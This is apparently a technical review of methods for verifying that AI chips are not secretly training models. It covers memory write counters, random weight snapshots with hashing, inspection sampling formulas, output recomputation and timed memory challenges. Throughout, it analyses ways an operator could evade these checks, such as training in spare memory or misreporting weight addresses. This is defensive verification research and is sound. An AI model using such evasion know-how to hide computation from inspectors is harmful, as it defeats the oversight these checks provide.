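The number of chips per copy cancels out. For a dense model, P equals A, so the model's size cancels too. This leaves the number of tokens each copy processes between updates and the chip's arithmetic speed relative to its bandwidth. The table compares the two Apertus runs with a much smaller test by Kukreja and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B on a single H200 with 512 tokens per step.

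| | Apertus 1.5 70B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Llama-3.1-8B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Tokens per copy per step | 262,144 | 16,384 | 512 |
| Time per step | 12 s | 1.5 s | 0.13 s |
| Working weights rewritten per chip | 4.4 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Bytes the memory could move | 40 TB | 5 TB | 0.57 TB |
| Share | 0.011% | 0.16% | 2.8% |

The marker is therefore weakest in the runs that matter most. A hobbyist's fine-tuning job on one chip uses a visible part of its memory bandwidth for weight writes, while a 2,048-chip pre-training run uses about one part in 9,000. A larger batch lowers the share further. A mixture-of-experts model raises the share, because the optimizer updates every expert while the arithmetic depends only on the active ones. If a tenth of the weights are active, the share is ten times higher, but it would still be near 0.1 percent for a batch like that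 of Apertus 70B.

A training chip does not keep its memory busy all the time, so a rough count of the actual traffic gives a fairer comparison than capacity does. The count assumes that the 70B model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers, both typical at this size, and that each layer saves the equivalent of 16 such sets of numbers for the backward pass. It also assumes that each chip does the whole optimizer update for the weights it holds.

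| One Apertus 70B chip, one step | Read | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 280 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Gradient sums | 289 GB | 280 GB |
| Saved activations | 172 GB | 172 GB |
| Master weights and running averages | 35 GB | 35 GB |
| Total | 776 GB | 491 GB |

By this count, the read-write ratio for the whole chip is about 1.6:1. It would still be about 1.6:1 without the write to the working weights, because that write makes up less than 1 percent of the bytes written. The count is a minimum because it leaves out short-lived activations, the error signals that pass between layers, and repeated reads of matrices too large for the chip's cache. These would add traffic but no weight writes.

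An aggregate counter would thus detect training almost entirely through gradients and activations. Training's read-write ratio is low compared with decode, but an inference server can come close to it while processing prompts and can match it when streaming weights from host memory. An operator could also raise the training ratio without skipping any weight updates, either by saving fewer activations or by processing more tokens at once so that gradients are added up less often.

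Each step reads the working weights 64 times and writes them once, so their read-to-write ratio is 64:1. Li and colleagues describe training as both reading and writing the weights heavily. That fits the small test on one H200, where each microbatch ends in an update, but it is a poor description of a large pre-training run, where the weights are nearly as static as in serving and most of the changes are to the gradients and optimizer state. Still, a counter confined to the right addresses could easily distinguish a 64:1 ratio from a region that receives no writes.

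### When chips gather weights into temporary buffers

The Apertus layout keeps a fixed set of weights on each chip. Many other runs use fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip permanently stores only a shard of every layer. Before computing a layer, the chip collects the missing shards from the other chips in its group (an all-gather) and assembles the full matrix in a temporary buffer. After computing the layer, it frees the buffer for another one. Fan and colleagues explain that this happens in both the forward and backward pass, for every microbatch.

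The chip now writes weights to its memory constantly, although their values change only at the optimizer step. Suppose the Apertus team had split the 70B model this way among groups of 64 chips, with the same 2,048 chips and the same batch. Each chip would store a 2.2 GB shard and process one sequence per step. It would copy the whole model into its buffers twice, writing 280 GB in total, and then update its shard at the end, so it would copy 128 bytes for every byte it updated.

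More generally, with M microbatches per step and r chips in a group, each chip writes 2Mr times as many bytes of gathered weights as of updated weights. The factor rises to 3Mr if the chip recomputes all its activations, because it must then gather the weights a third time for each microbatch. An operator with spare memory can lower the factor by keeping the gathered weights between microbatches.

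The writes that indicate training go to the shard, a small region that the chip rewrites once per step. A counter on the buffers would record many writes, but these show only that the chip is assembling layers from pieces, which a serving system that streams its weights also does. Some weights may not be in shards. Fan and colleagues let operators leave small matrices whole on every chip, because splitting them saves little memory and can require a lot of padding. Spreading one small matrix in DeepSeek-V4-Pro across 64 chips would have quadrupled its size.

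To save time, this software can record all the operations of a training step once and then replay them, which requires every buffer to stay at the same address. This would help an inspector, because a layout the operator disclosed at the start of a run would mostly remain valid. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because a batch that sends too many tokens to the same chip forces the software to discard the recording and make a new one.

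When Fan and colleagues store weights in an 8-bit format, the optimizer still writes about 2 bytes per parameter to the shard at every step, the same as with a single 16-bit copy. This is because each shard contains two 8-bit versions of the weights, one arranged for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, and the optimizer updates both. The master weights stay at 32 bits by default.

### How well traffic models match the counters

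A verifier might try to improve on the arithmetic above by predicting a declared workload's memory traffic precisely and looking for a surplus of writes. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, built a model that could serve as a starting point. It predicts how many bytes a workload moves at each level of memory, in order to estimate the energy use of chips that do not exist yet. They checked the predictions against hardware counters in 151 runs on two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100. The runs covered prefill, decode and training, with models of 0.36 to 30 billion parameters.

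The model's average error for bytes moved to and from HBM was 5.3 percent over the 99 runs on the A100. Most of that accuracy comes from tracking the chip's cache. A version with no cache had an error of 263 percent because it counted every repeated read of a matrix as HBM traffic. A version with an unlimited cache was off by 43.5 percent. A version with the right cache size that emptied the cache after each operation was off by 10.6 percent, and letting data stay in the cache between operations halved that error.

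The cache matters particularly for writes. When the chip produces an intermediate result, it goes into the cache first and moves to HBM only when other data pushes it out. If the program has already finished with the result and reused its space, the old data never reaches HBM. A counter at the memory controller therefore misses some short-lived activations, and how many it misses depends on the chip. In one of the chip designs that Karfakis and colleagues simulated, removing the cache would have multiplied memory traffic during training by 2.6. This difference alone could give two chips running the same training job quite different whole-chip ratios. The counter can't miss new weights in the same way, at least in a large model, because they don't fit in the cache. The A100's cache holds 40 MB, and an Apertus chip has to keep 4.4 GB of working weights until the next step.

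An average error of 5.3 percent is good enough for estimating energy but much too large for detecting weight writes in total traffic. In the Apertus example, the write to the working weights is at most 0.35 percent of all the bytes the chip moves, about a fifteenth of that error. Karfakis and colleagues also combine reads with writes, and training with inference, in the 5.3 percent figure, so their results do not show how well the model would predict writes alone. An inspector looking for an undeclared optimizer step would do better to examine the region that holds the weights than the chip's total traffic.

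## Weight snapshots and periodic hashing

An inspector can record the contents of the weight region at different times and compare them with what the operator has declared, without observing any writes. Shavit published the most detailed plan of this kind in 2023, for catching large training runs that break a rule.

### From snapshot to training record

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. At every clock cycle, the firmware has a small chance of briefly freezing the chip. It then copies the weights in the chip's memory, usually a shard of the full model, to the host computer, where the prover must keep them. It also computes a digest of the same memory with a publicly agreed hash function. The firmware can store the digest on the chip, in permanent memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip can sign the digest, send it to a server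 that the verifier trusts, and wait for confirmation before resuming work.

The timing has to be random. An operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

The digest hides the weights but commits the prover to them, because the prover could not find another shard with the same digest. The verifier later collects digests from a sample of chips and asks the prover to explain each one with a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data in order, the run's settings (including its random seed) and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. To protect trade secrets, the prover first hands over only hashes of the transcript and puts the files themselves in a small offline cluster that both sides trust. There the verifier reruns the training between a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints and checks that the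 results come close to the recorded weights and to the snapshot. An authentic transcript shows how much computation the run used, so the verifier can compare it with a limit in FLOP.

Checking transcripts is the least developed part of the plan. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same training diverge, so the match can only be approximate, which leaves room for forgery. A prover could also claim the snapshot was the random starting point of a run that never began. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, close some of these gaps. They derive the starting weights and the data order from the dataset, so the prover can't pick convenient ones, and they test whether each checkpoint has briefly memorized the data it supposedly just trained on. These checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run. The checks caught every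 attack then known from earlier work, but Choi and colleagues say the methods are not provably robust.

### How many chips to inspect

An operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security features, so Shavit adds inspections. The inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads its log and looks for signs of tampering. This also requires a register of who owns every chip, since a sample is of little use if the operator has a secret stock. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

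s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

The table explains the symbols, with values for a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run | 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| a | Computation per chip per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (an H100 at full speed) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
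| T_m | Monitoring period | 30 days |
| C | Chips the prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| s | Chips to inspect per period | 245 |

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, here 82. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. Snapshots arrive at random at an average rate f, so the chance that a participating chip has logged at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent. The product of these two chances, about 1 in 1,300, is the chance that a single inspection finds incriminating evidence. The logarithms convert this into the number of inspections needed for a 90 percent chance of finding such evidence, and the last factor spreads them over the length of the run.

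That comes to about 2,980 inspections a year, or 3 percent of the operator's chips. The same row of Shavit's table gives 29 inspections for an operator with 1,000 chips and 299,000 for one with 10 million, so the share hardly changes with the number of chips. It does fall as runs get larger, and for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator with 100,000 chips would face 771 inspections a year.

The formula overestimates the number of inspections needed because it assumes that chips work at full speed. The Apertus chips achieved about a third of that, so a real run would occupy about three times as many chips and need about a third as many inspections. However, the guarantee covers only runs that go on to twice the limit, because a snapshot from before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation. Shavit also checked whether an operator could avoid detection by changing the number of chips.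 Training on fewer chips for longer lowered the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, and using more chips for a shorter time raised it.

### Two simpler tests for serving chips

In a footnote, Shavit calls inference a particularly straightforward case, because the verifier can take snapshots of the weights in memory and check them afterward in a similar way. He does not develop the point. A chip that serves one fixed model should hold the same weights every time it is checked, which makes two simpler tests possible. Shavit does not propose either test, and they require a training transcript only if a chip fails.

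In a declared-model test, the operator registers each model it intends to serve, and the verifier keeps their digests. A snapshot passes if its digest is on the list. A single snapshot taken during a training run is enough to expose the run if the first optimizer step is complete. In the Apertus run, the first step would be complete after about 12 seconds.

A change test needs no list. The verifier compares two digests of the same region, taken at different times, and checks whether they differ. The test can detect an update only if it happens between the two digests, and a difference shows only that something in the region changed.

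If looks come at random at a rate f over a run of T days, the chances of at least one look and of at least two are

1 − e^(−fT) and 1 − e^(−fT)(1 + fT)

At 0.1 looks a day over 30 days, this gives 95 percent for the declared-model test and 80 percent for the change test. For a run of 16 days, the length of the Apertus continuation, the figures are 80 and 48 percent. The change test needs only one look during the run if the verifier has a digest from before the run began and the operator claims to have served the same model ever since.

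These chances are for a single chip. With 2,048 chips training together, the firmware on at least one of them would take a snapshot every seven minutes on average. If the chips reported their digests to a server, the declared-model test would probably expose the run within an hour, and the change test would have about a two-in-three chance of exposing it within eight hours. If inspectors had to collect the logs by hand, the number of chips they visited would again limit detection.

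A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove training, because an unlisted digest could come from a model that someone trained elsewhere. Neither test shows how much computation went into the weights, so the verifier would still need a transcript to determine that.

### Why rarer updates barely help the operator

With looks ten days apart on average, a chip in the Apertus run would update its weights about 72,000 times between two of them. A digest comparison needs only one of those updates. If the operator waits a time u between updates, the chances of detection become

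declared-model test: 1 − e^(−f(T − u))

change test: 1 − e^(−fT)[1 + (T/u)(e^(fu) − 1)]

For a 30-day run and 0.1 looks a day, the results are as follows.

| Time between updates | Declared-model test | Change test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 95.0% | 80.1% |
| 1 hour | 95.0% | 80.1% |
| 1 day | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| 10 days | 86.5% | 69.4% |

Writing the weights every hour instead of every 12 seconds cuts the number of weight writes by a factor of 300. That would matter a great deal to an inspector who counts writes, but it has almost no effect on either digest test. Even an operator who changed the weights only once every ten days would probably fail both tests.

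Updating weights less often makes it easier for an operator to disguise training by registering each updated version as a new model. An operator could do this with one update a day, but could not plausibly declare 300 new models an hour. The verifier would have to limit how often operators can add models, or require evidence of where each model came from.

### Hashing memory in blocks

A conventional hash function works through its input in sequence, combining each block with the result so far. This wastes the thousands of parallel units on an AI chip. A Merkle tree avoids the problem by hashing every block separately. It then joins neighboring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest, the root, is left. For four blocks b₁ to b₄ and a hash function h,

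root = h( h(h(b₁), h(b₂)), h(h(b₃), h(b₄)) )

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents software that hashes a model's weights on the GPU, in blocks of 8,192 bytes, to check before the model is used that nobody has altered it. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running the check is honest. A verifier can't assume that about a prover, but the computation is the same. The software can also produce a digest for each layer, so an inspector could see which layers had changed.

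An H100's 80 GB of memory divides into 9.8 million blocks, which form a tree with 24 levels. To show that one block belongs to a declared model, the prover needs only the block and 24 digests, about 9 kilobytes in total, which makes spot checks possible. If an operator has altered 1 percent of the blocks, a random sample of 459 blocks, or 3.8 MB, has a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered block. Ordinary training changes nearly every block, so a smaller sample would detect it, but a run that trains only an adapter and leaves the base weights fixed would pass the check.

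If hashes cover only a sample of the weights, the operator must not be able to predict which weights are sampled. *Gleam* (2026), software for sharing GPUs over a network, identifies pieces of a model by hashing only the first 1,024 bits (128 bytes) of each, which takes 5 milliseconds for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. That works for looking up known weights, but an operator could retrain everything after the first 128 bytes of each piece and keep the same hashes.

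The tree also helps distinguish training from accidental changes. Training changes almost all the blocks at the bottom of the tree, whereas a stray particle that flips one bit in memory changes only one. The root alone can't be used to tell them apart, because either one changes it completely.

Engineers who only want to catch accidental errors can use weaker hash functions. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing cached attention data to detect flipped bits, and notes that detecting random faults doesn't require cryptographic collision resistance. A verifier does need it, because a prover might look for different weights that give the same digest.

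### What each look costs

At its rated 3.35 TB per second, an H100 could read all 80 GB of its memory in 24 milliseconds, but hashing takes longer. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, and that their GPU software was up to 269 times faster for the same model. If both figures refer to the same hash function, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds. At 32 bits per weight, that is roughly 66 GB per second, less than a tenth of their GPU's memory bandwidth.

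CPU hashing speeds vary widely. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system for settling disputes about outsourced training, took around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip to hash the weights and Adam optimizer state of a model with 8 billion parameters, or about 6.4 GB per second. The table applies these rates to the full memory of an H100 and to the working weights on one Apertus chip. It assumes a link of 64 GB per second for the copy to the host.

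| Operation | 80 GB (full memory) | 4.4 GB (weights only) |
|---|---|---|
| Read at rated bandwidth | 0.02 s | 0.001 s |
| Hash on the GPU | 1.2 s | 0.07 s |
| Hash on a CPU | 12.5 s | 0.7 s |
| Copy to the host | 1.25 s | 0.07 s |

Hashing the full memory on the GPU and copying it would thus pause a chip for about 2.5 seconds. This is trivial for serving, because a chip paused once every ten days loses three millionths of its time. The loss is still tiny even if seven other chips have to wait with it. A few users would wait slightly longer for an answer.

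Permitted training would bear more of the cost, because the other chips in a run have to wait for the one that is frozen. With n chips and a pause of d seconds, the share of time lost is roughly

n × f × d / 86,400

The overhead is 0.6 percent for 2,048 chips and full snapshots. For a synchronized run on 100,000 chips it would be 29 percent, which no developer would accept, but it falls to 1.6 percent if the firmware handles only the 4.4 GB of weights. Shavit recommends the lowest frequency that still gives reliable detection, and suggests that operators would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent. A trusted server could coordinate less frequent snapshots, but the operator might then swap the weights before passing the server's signal to the chips.

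Work on protecting models from tampering and memory faults suggests that even constant checking can add little to execution time. *SILK* (2026) describes circuits that authenticate weights as a chip reads them, because a check when the model loads can't detect later changes. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the circuits added 0.41 percent to execution time, compared with 1.95 percent for a more conventional design. These figures are for a small compressed model, and the method needs new hardware.

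### Finding the weights

The firmware needs the addresses of the weights to hash them. Shavit suggests logging the regions that the prover says contain weights, along with the compiled program, so that the verifier can later check the claim against the source code. A stricter option is for a server trusted by the verifier to approve each program before the chip will run it.

Serving makes this easier because, according to *CloakLM* (2026), served weights stay in large, predictable regions of memory from startup until the service ends. Gan and Ghodsi, however, found that each layer's weights were in one piece but the layers were scattered across memory. Their software keeps a table of addresses and hashes each piece in place, because gathering the pieces first would take twice the memory, which a full chip doesn't have.

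An operator could supply such a table and would gain nothing by lying in a declared-model test, because wrong addresses give a wrong digest. The change test is easier to fool, because an operator could point the inspector to a region that never changes and train somewhere else.

Automatic detection doesn't solve this, because *Gleam* recognizes weights by their unchanging values and rejects any block in which a part has changed. That works for a served model, but it would miss weights that are being updated, which are the ones an inspector of hidden training needs to find. Operators may also have good reasons to conceal the layout. *CloakLM* proposes obfuscating it to make the model harder for thieves to copy, and a verifier would then need the key to the arrangement.

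### Trusting the firmware

The scheme fails if the operator can install firmware that skips the snapshots. Shavit proposes that chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, who would sign only versions that include the logging. Chips would also have to reject older versions and prove remotely which version they run. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

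The manufacturer might still help its own government hide a back door. Shavit recommends open designs for the security circuits, so that other countries can examine them, but leaves supply-chain attacks outside the scope of his paper. Hundreds of thousands of older chips also lack the necessary features, which may be impossible to add. Signed firmware backed by inspections may be enough between a regulator and a company, but it is the weakest part of the plan between rival states.

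### Weights held elsewhere

An operator could pass both digest tests by leaving the declared model in place and training another one elsewhere in memory. Legtchenko's group estimated that the KV cache takes up about half of a serving chip's HBM, or about 40 GB on an H100. At 18 bytes per parameter, an operator could train about 2.2 billion parameters in that space, before counting activations, which is as many as each chip held in the Apertus run.

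The verifier could respond by hashing all of the memory and asking the operator to account for everything in it. Cached attention data change constantly, so there is no fixed digest to compare them with, but the verifier could require the operator to supply the prompts and then recompute the data from them. Recomputing takes far more work than comparing digests, so it would be practical to check only a small sample.

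Another approach is to fill all free memory with random data, leaving no room for a second model, and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of the data under a time limit. Cankaya describes this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An operator who had stored the data on another machine would answer too slowly, because reading local memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours, so the method would suit occasional inspections better than daily use. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

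### Changes that are not training

Operators load, replace and merge models for ordinary reasons, and each change triggers the change test. The declared-model test still works after these changes as long as every model is on the register. The verifier also has to allow for different layouts, because splitting a model across eight chips instead of four changes each chip's digest.

The verifier might also take a snapshot while a model is still loading. *JointServe* (2026) swaps several models in and out of memory and starts processing a prompt before the last layers have loaded. A snapshot taken during loading would not match any complete model. With a digest for each layer, the verifier could confirm that the layers already in memory belong to a declared model, then check the rest in the next snapshot.

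### Recomputing outputs instead

Some researchers would avoid looking inside the chip. Cankaya argues that rival states are unlikely to trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical doping of its silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also says that three decades of work in nuclear arms control have produced jointly trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks.

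The alternative is to check what the chips produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world. These devices hash all passing traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The prover can check that no secrets leak because glass fiber splitters give it a copy of everything the verifier receives.

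The prover keeps the original traffic. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover supplies the matching data to an isolated evaluation cluster in the prover's facility. The cluster reruns the declared model on the recorded input and compares its output with the recorded output. If the prover had served different weights, the two outputs should differ.

Cankaya says that to get an exact match, evaluators need to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so keeping the record should add little overhead. Arun and colleagues instead force every machine to do its arithmetic in the same order, which added around 60 percent to the running time of a small Llama model on an A100. With either method, if about 2,300 random samples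 all match, the verifier can be 90 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs are false, however large the data center is.

Checks that save compute by not rerunning the whole model can miss changes in the weights. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes its own method of sampled verification, reports that a leading system that compares activations from the last layers misses some small weight edits that leave those activations intact. A digest of the weights would reveal any such edit.

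Recomputation is weaker against hidden training, because it can show that the recorded answers came from the declared model but not that the chips did nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues' device makes the results of covert work hard to smuggle out of the data center, but they acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work. To catch the training, a verifier would have to monitor the much heavier traffic between chips, or show that the declared work accounts for all the computing capacity. Cankaya also lists timed memory challenges as an optional addition. An operator who answered customers honestly during the day and trained another model on the same chips at night would pass every recomputation. A snapshot at a random moment could catch that operator, but only if the verifier trusts the firmware that takes it.

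## Counting writes at the memory controller

A write counter could run continuously, so an operator could not evade it by restoring the declared model before the next snapshot, because the counter would record the restoration as a write. But the counter's usefulness depends on what information reaches the memory controller and how closely the writes that arrive there match what a program did.

### What reaches the controller

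Each request to a memory controller contains a physical address, a direction (read or write) and a size. A circuit could therefore count the writes to any range of addresses and record when they arrived. The request does not identify the program that sent it or the tensor (an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix) that the address belongs to. Programs use virtual addresses, which the chip translates into physical ones before the request reaches the controller, so a matrix that is contiguous in virtual memory may be stored in scattered blocks of physical memory.

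AI chips also have several controllers. An H100 has ten, and it spreads neighboring addresses across them so they can work in parallel. To count the writes to one matrix, an inspector would have to add up readings from all ten.

### From the program to DRAM

Suppose an optimizer has computed new values for 32 neighboring weights of 2 bytes each. On an Nvidia chip, 32 threads running together each issue one store. The hardware merges the 32 stores into one 64-byte request and sends it to the L2, the last cache before memory. The L2 handles data in 32-byte sectors, so a counter there would record two sector writes. The L2 is a write-back cache, which means it keeps the new values until it needs the space for something else. The memory controller then receives two 32-byte writes to DRAM for the original 32 stores.

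If the program changes the same weights again before they leave the cache, the controller still receives only two writes. The count can also overstate how much changed, because a program that changes one weight in each sector can end up writing 32 bytes to memory for every 2 bytes it changes.

A large model is far too big for the cache, so caching can't hide its weight writes. A model with 10 million parameters would fit in a cache like the A100's, and a program could update it several times for each write that reaches DRAM, but such a model is far too small for a treaty to restrict.

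The number of writes also depends on how the programmer arranged the work. In *Fast and Memory-Efficient Wavelet Convolutions via I/O-Aware Reformulation*, Aflalo, Finder and colleagues (2026) rewrote a layer used in image-recognition networks. By their estimate, the new version moves about 2.55 times less data to and from HBM, although it computes the same function apart from rounding. One stage of the original layer takes three steps, each of which reads N numbers from memory and writes N back. The new version combines these steps, reading N numbers once and writing 1.25N. This cuts the stage's writes by more than half and changes its read-write ratio from 1:1 to 0.8:1. To work out how many writes to expect, a verifier therefore needs the program that runs the model as well as the model's design.

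### What current chips report

The easiest memory measurements to get are percentages that don't separate reads from writes. Data centers commonly monitor Nvidia chips with the company's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* defines DCGM's memory metric as the share of cycles in which the memory interface is "sending or receiving data". NVML, the library that Rahman and Tajdari used, offers a similar metric, which Nvidia's *GPM Enums* defines as the memory bandwidth in use as a percentage of the theoretical maximum.

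In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) analyzed a month of DCGM readings from 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer with A100 chips. They estimated how fast a job moved data by multiplying the share of cycles in which memory was active by the chip's peak memory bandwidth. For an H100 with memory active in 50 percent of cycles, the same calculation gives about 1.7 TB per second. That traffic could be nearly all reads, as in decode, or have 1.6 bytes read for each byte written, as in the Apertus example.

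These readings are also infrequent compared with the length of an optimizer update, which would take 25 to 100 milliseconds in the Apertus example. Perlmutter's staff set DCGM to take a reading every 10 seconds. The NVML metric works only on Hopper chips (the H100's generation) or newer, and Nvidia's *GPM Functions* tells programmers to leave more than 100 milliseconds between readings.

DCGM does report sent and received bytes per second separately for the chip's external links. These are PCIe, which connects the chip to the host computer, and NVLink, which connects it to other Nvidia chips. An inspector could use these figures to check an innocent explanation for a weight write. If an operator says a server loaded a new 140 GB model from the host, about 140 GB should have arrived over PCIe. In an optimizer step, by contrast, the chip computes the new weights itself or receives them from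 other chips in the run.

Nvidia also offers a service for monitoring fleets of machines. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the service's recurring measurements come from DCGM and related sources, so it probably has the same limits. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes maximum memory bandwidth for MI3xx chips, but an inspector couldn't use that to work out how much a chip wrote.

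Separate totals for reads and writes are available mainly in tools that help programmers make their code faster. Niu and colleagues used one of these tools to record HBM reads and writes on the GH200. Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, can report the memory traffic of each kernel, a routine that the chip runs as a unit. The profiler runs the kernel several times to collect all its measurements.

An inspector looking for weight writes would need counts for each memory region, but these are the least developed. Nvidia's L2 cache has "aperture" counters that separate traffic to buffers in GPU memory from traffic to buffers in CPU memory. This is much too coarse to isolate weight writes, because weights, activations and the KV cache normally all sit in GPU memory. Panigrahy and colleagues found that Nsight Compute could read these counters by rerunning kernels, but that nobody could sample them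 while a program ran normally.

| Measurement | Available on Nvidia chips | Works during normal operation | Isolates weight writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory activity or bandwidth in use, as a percentage | Through DCGM, and through NVML from Hopper onward | Yes | No |
| Bytes read and bytes written, whole chip | Through profiling tools | Yes, on the GB10 | No |
| Writes per memory region | Only GPU buffers versus CPU buffers | No | No |

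Software might be able to find the weight region even if the operator does not disclose it. A forum post, *reverse engineering the memory layout of gpu inference*, claims that raw performance events are enough to reconstruct where a GPU keeps its data while serving a model. An inspector looking for hidden training would need to do this for a program that is updating its weights, and the operator may be trying to conceal them.

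### A live count on a desktop system

Panigrahy and colleagues' study of the GB10 is the closest anyone has come to counting writes live. The GB10, the processor in Nvidia's DGX Spark and similar desktop machines, ran the Mistral server described earlier. Its GPU has no memory of its own and shares 128 GB of DRAM with the CPU. The software on the two machines they tested had no counter for traffic between the GPU and memory, so they counted at the L2. A separate process used an Nvidia programming interface to sample hardware counters every 10 milliseconds while the observed program ran normally, without attaching to it.

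They used five counters. Two cover all the GPU's memory reads and writes, two cover only those made by kernels, and one covers the copy engines, circuits that move blocks of data without using the GPU's cores. If S_r is the number of sectors the L2 had to fetch from memory, S_w the number of sectors written and S_c the number the copy engines handled, then

bytes read = 32 × S_r

bytes written = 32 × S_w

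bytes copied = 32 × S_c / 2

The last line divides by two because each copied byte passes through the L2 twice, once as a read and once as a write. The first two lines already include copies, and dividing one by the other gives the read-write ratio for the whole chip.

Some counters did not measure what their names suggested. One that seemed to count memory transactions counted address translations, and each translation corresponded to between 2,055 and 3,690 bytes, depending on the type of buffer. Another counted every read, including those served from the cache. When a test program repeatedly read a 16 MiB buffer that fit in the cache, only 0.12 percent of the bytes it read came from memory.

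To check their method, Panigrahy and colleagues moved known amounts of data, 2 to 4 GiB at a time. The counts were within 0.28 percent of the true volume on one machine and within 0.005 percent on the other. The first machine was running a graphical desktop, whose screen updates also read memory. In another test with different access patterns, the count was within 0.19 percent of the number of sectors the program had touched.

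The exception was pageable memory, which the operating system is free to move. When a program wrote to it, the counters showed 15.2 percent more sector writes than expected. Panigrahy and colleagues don't know whether the extra writes are real or a result of how the counters work, and they advise comparing only workloads that use the same type of memory. Weights on a data-center chip don't normally sit in pageable memory, so the problem may not arise there. If it did, the excess would be much larger than the signal in a whole-chip count, since the new working weights in the Apertus example made up only about 0.9 percent of the bytes written.

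Qwen3 4B, a small language model observed from outside in the same way as Mistral, also read about as much memory as expected from its size. The counters showed 7.52 GiB read per token during decode, compared with a predicted 7.49 GiB. On the Mistral server, reads and writes together ran at 226 GB per second in decode and 125 GB per second in prefill. Sampling the counters changed the running time of a test job by at most 0.53 percent, which was less than the normal variation between runs.

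The counts cover the whole GPU, so an inspector can't tell from them which program or region a write belongs to. Only one process can read the counters at a time, so an operator might be able to block an inspector by starting a reader first. The L2 tends to count more writes than reach DRAM, but this could help an inspector, since the count would include repeated updates to a very small model that a counter at the controller would miss.

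The study didn't include a training run. Sampling every 10 milliseconds would give two to ten readings during a weight update of the length estimated for Apertus. But the chip also writes gradients and activations throughout the training step, so an inspector would still have to work out which writes went to the weights.

### The cost of detailed profiling

Profilers give more detail but slow the program down severely. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the profiler Nsight Compute to check whether a served model is as large as its provider claims, which could expose a cloud company that charges for a large model but runs a small one. The published code (sept-usc's *Wave*) includes tests on an H100 and two consumer chips, with claimed minimum sizes 25 percent below and above the model's real size.

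Rahman and Tajdari put the running time added by this method at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. No commercial service could operate this slowly, but an inspector might use the method for a short test on a few chips.

Most of the overhead probably comes from repetition, since sampling a few counters added almost none in the GB10 study. A chip can record only a limited number of measurements at once, so Nsight Compute reruns each kernel to collect the rest. It also runs kernels one at a time, even if they would normally overlap. An inspector would therefore not see the program run as it normally does. The profiler also misses copies that Nvidia's driver makes without a kernel. An operator could exploit this by computing new weights in one buffer and having the driver copy them into the region that holds the model.

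### When neither the host nor the chip can be trusted

All these tools assume that the counters and the software that reads them can be trusted. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence that doesn't depend on either. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

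They tested three puzzles that load different parts of the chip. The first is a search for an input whose hash falls below a set value, which keeps many of the chip's threads and much of its memory busy. The second is a long chain of calculations that must run in order. The third is a search built on multiplying very large matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI work. Each puzzle took longer when the chip was also serving a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The hash search relies on luck, so its timing varies a lot and a verifier needs many samples. The chain's timing is much more predictable.

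In the fourth test, the verifier fills a large part of the HBM with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on that data and on a fresh random number. The hash function reads the data in an order that can't be known in advance. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, every read goes over the slower PCIe link. With 60 GB of data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect even over a network. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same chip, it pushed part of the test data out of HBM, and the hashes took longer to come back.

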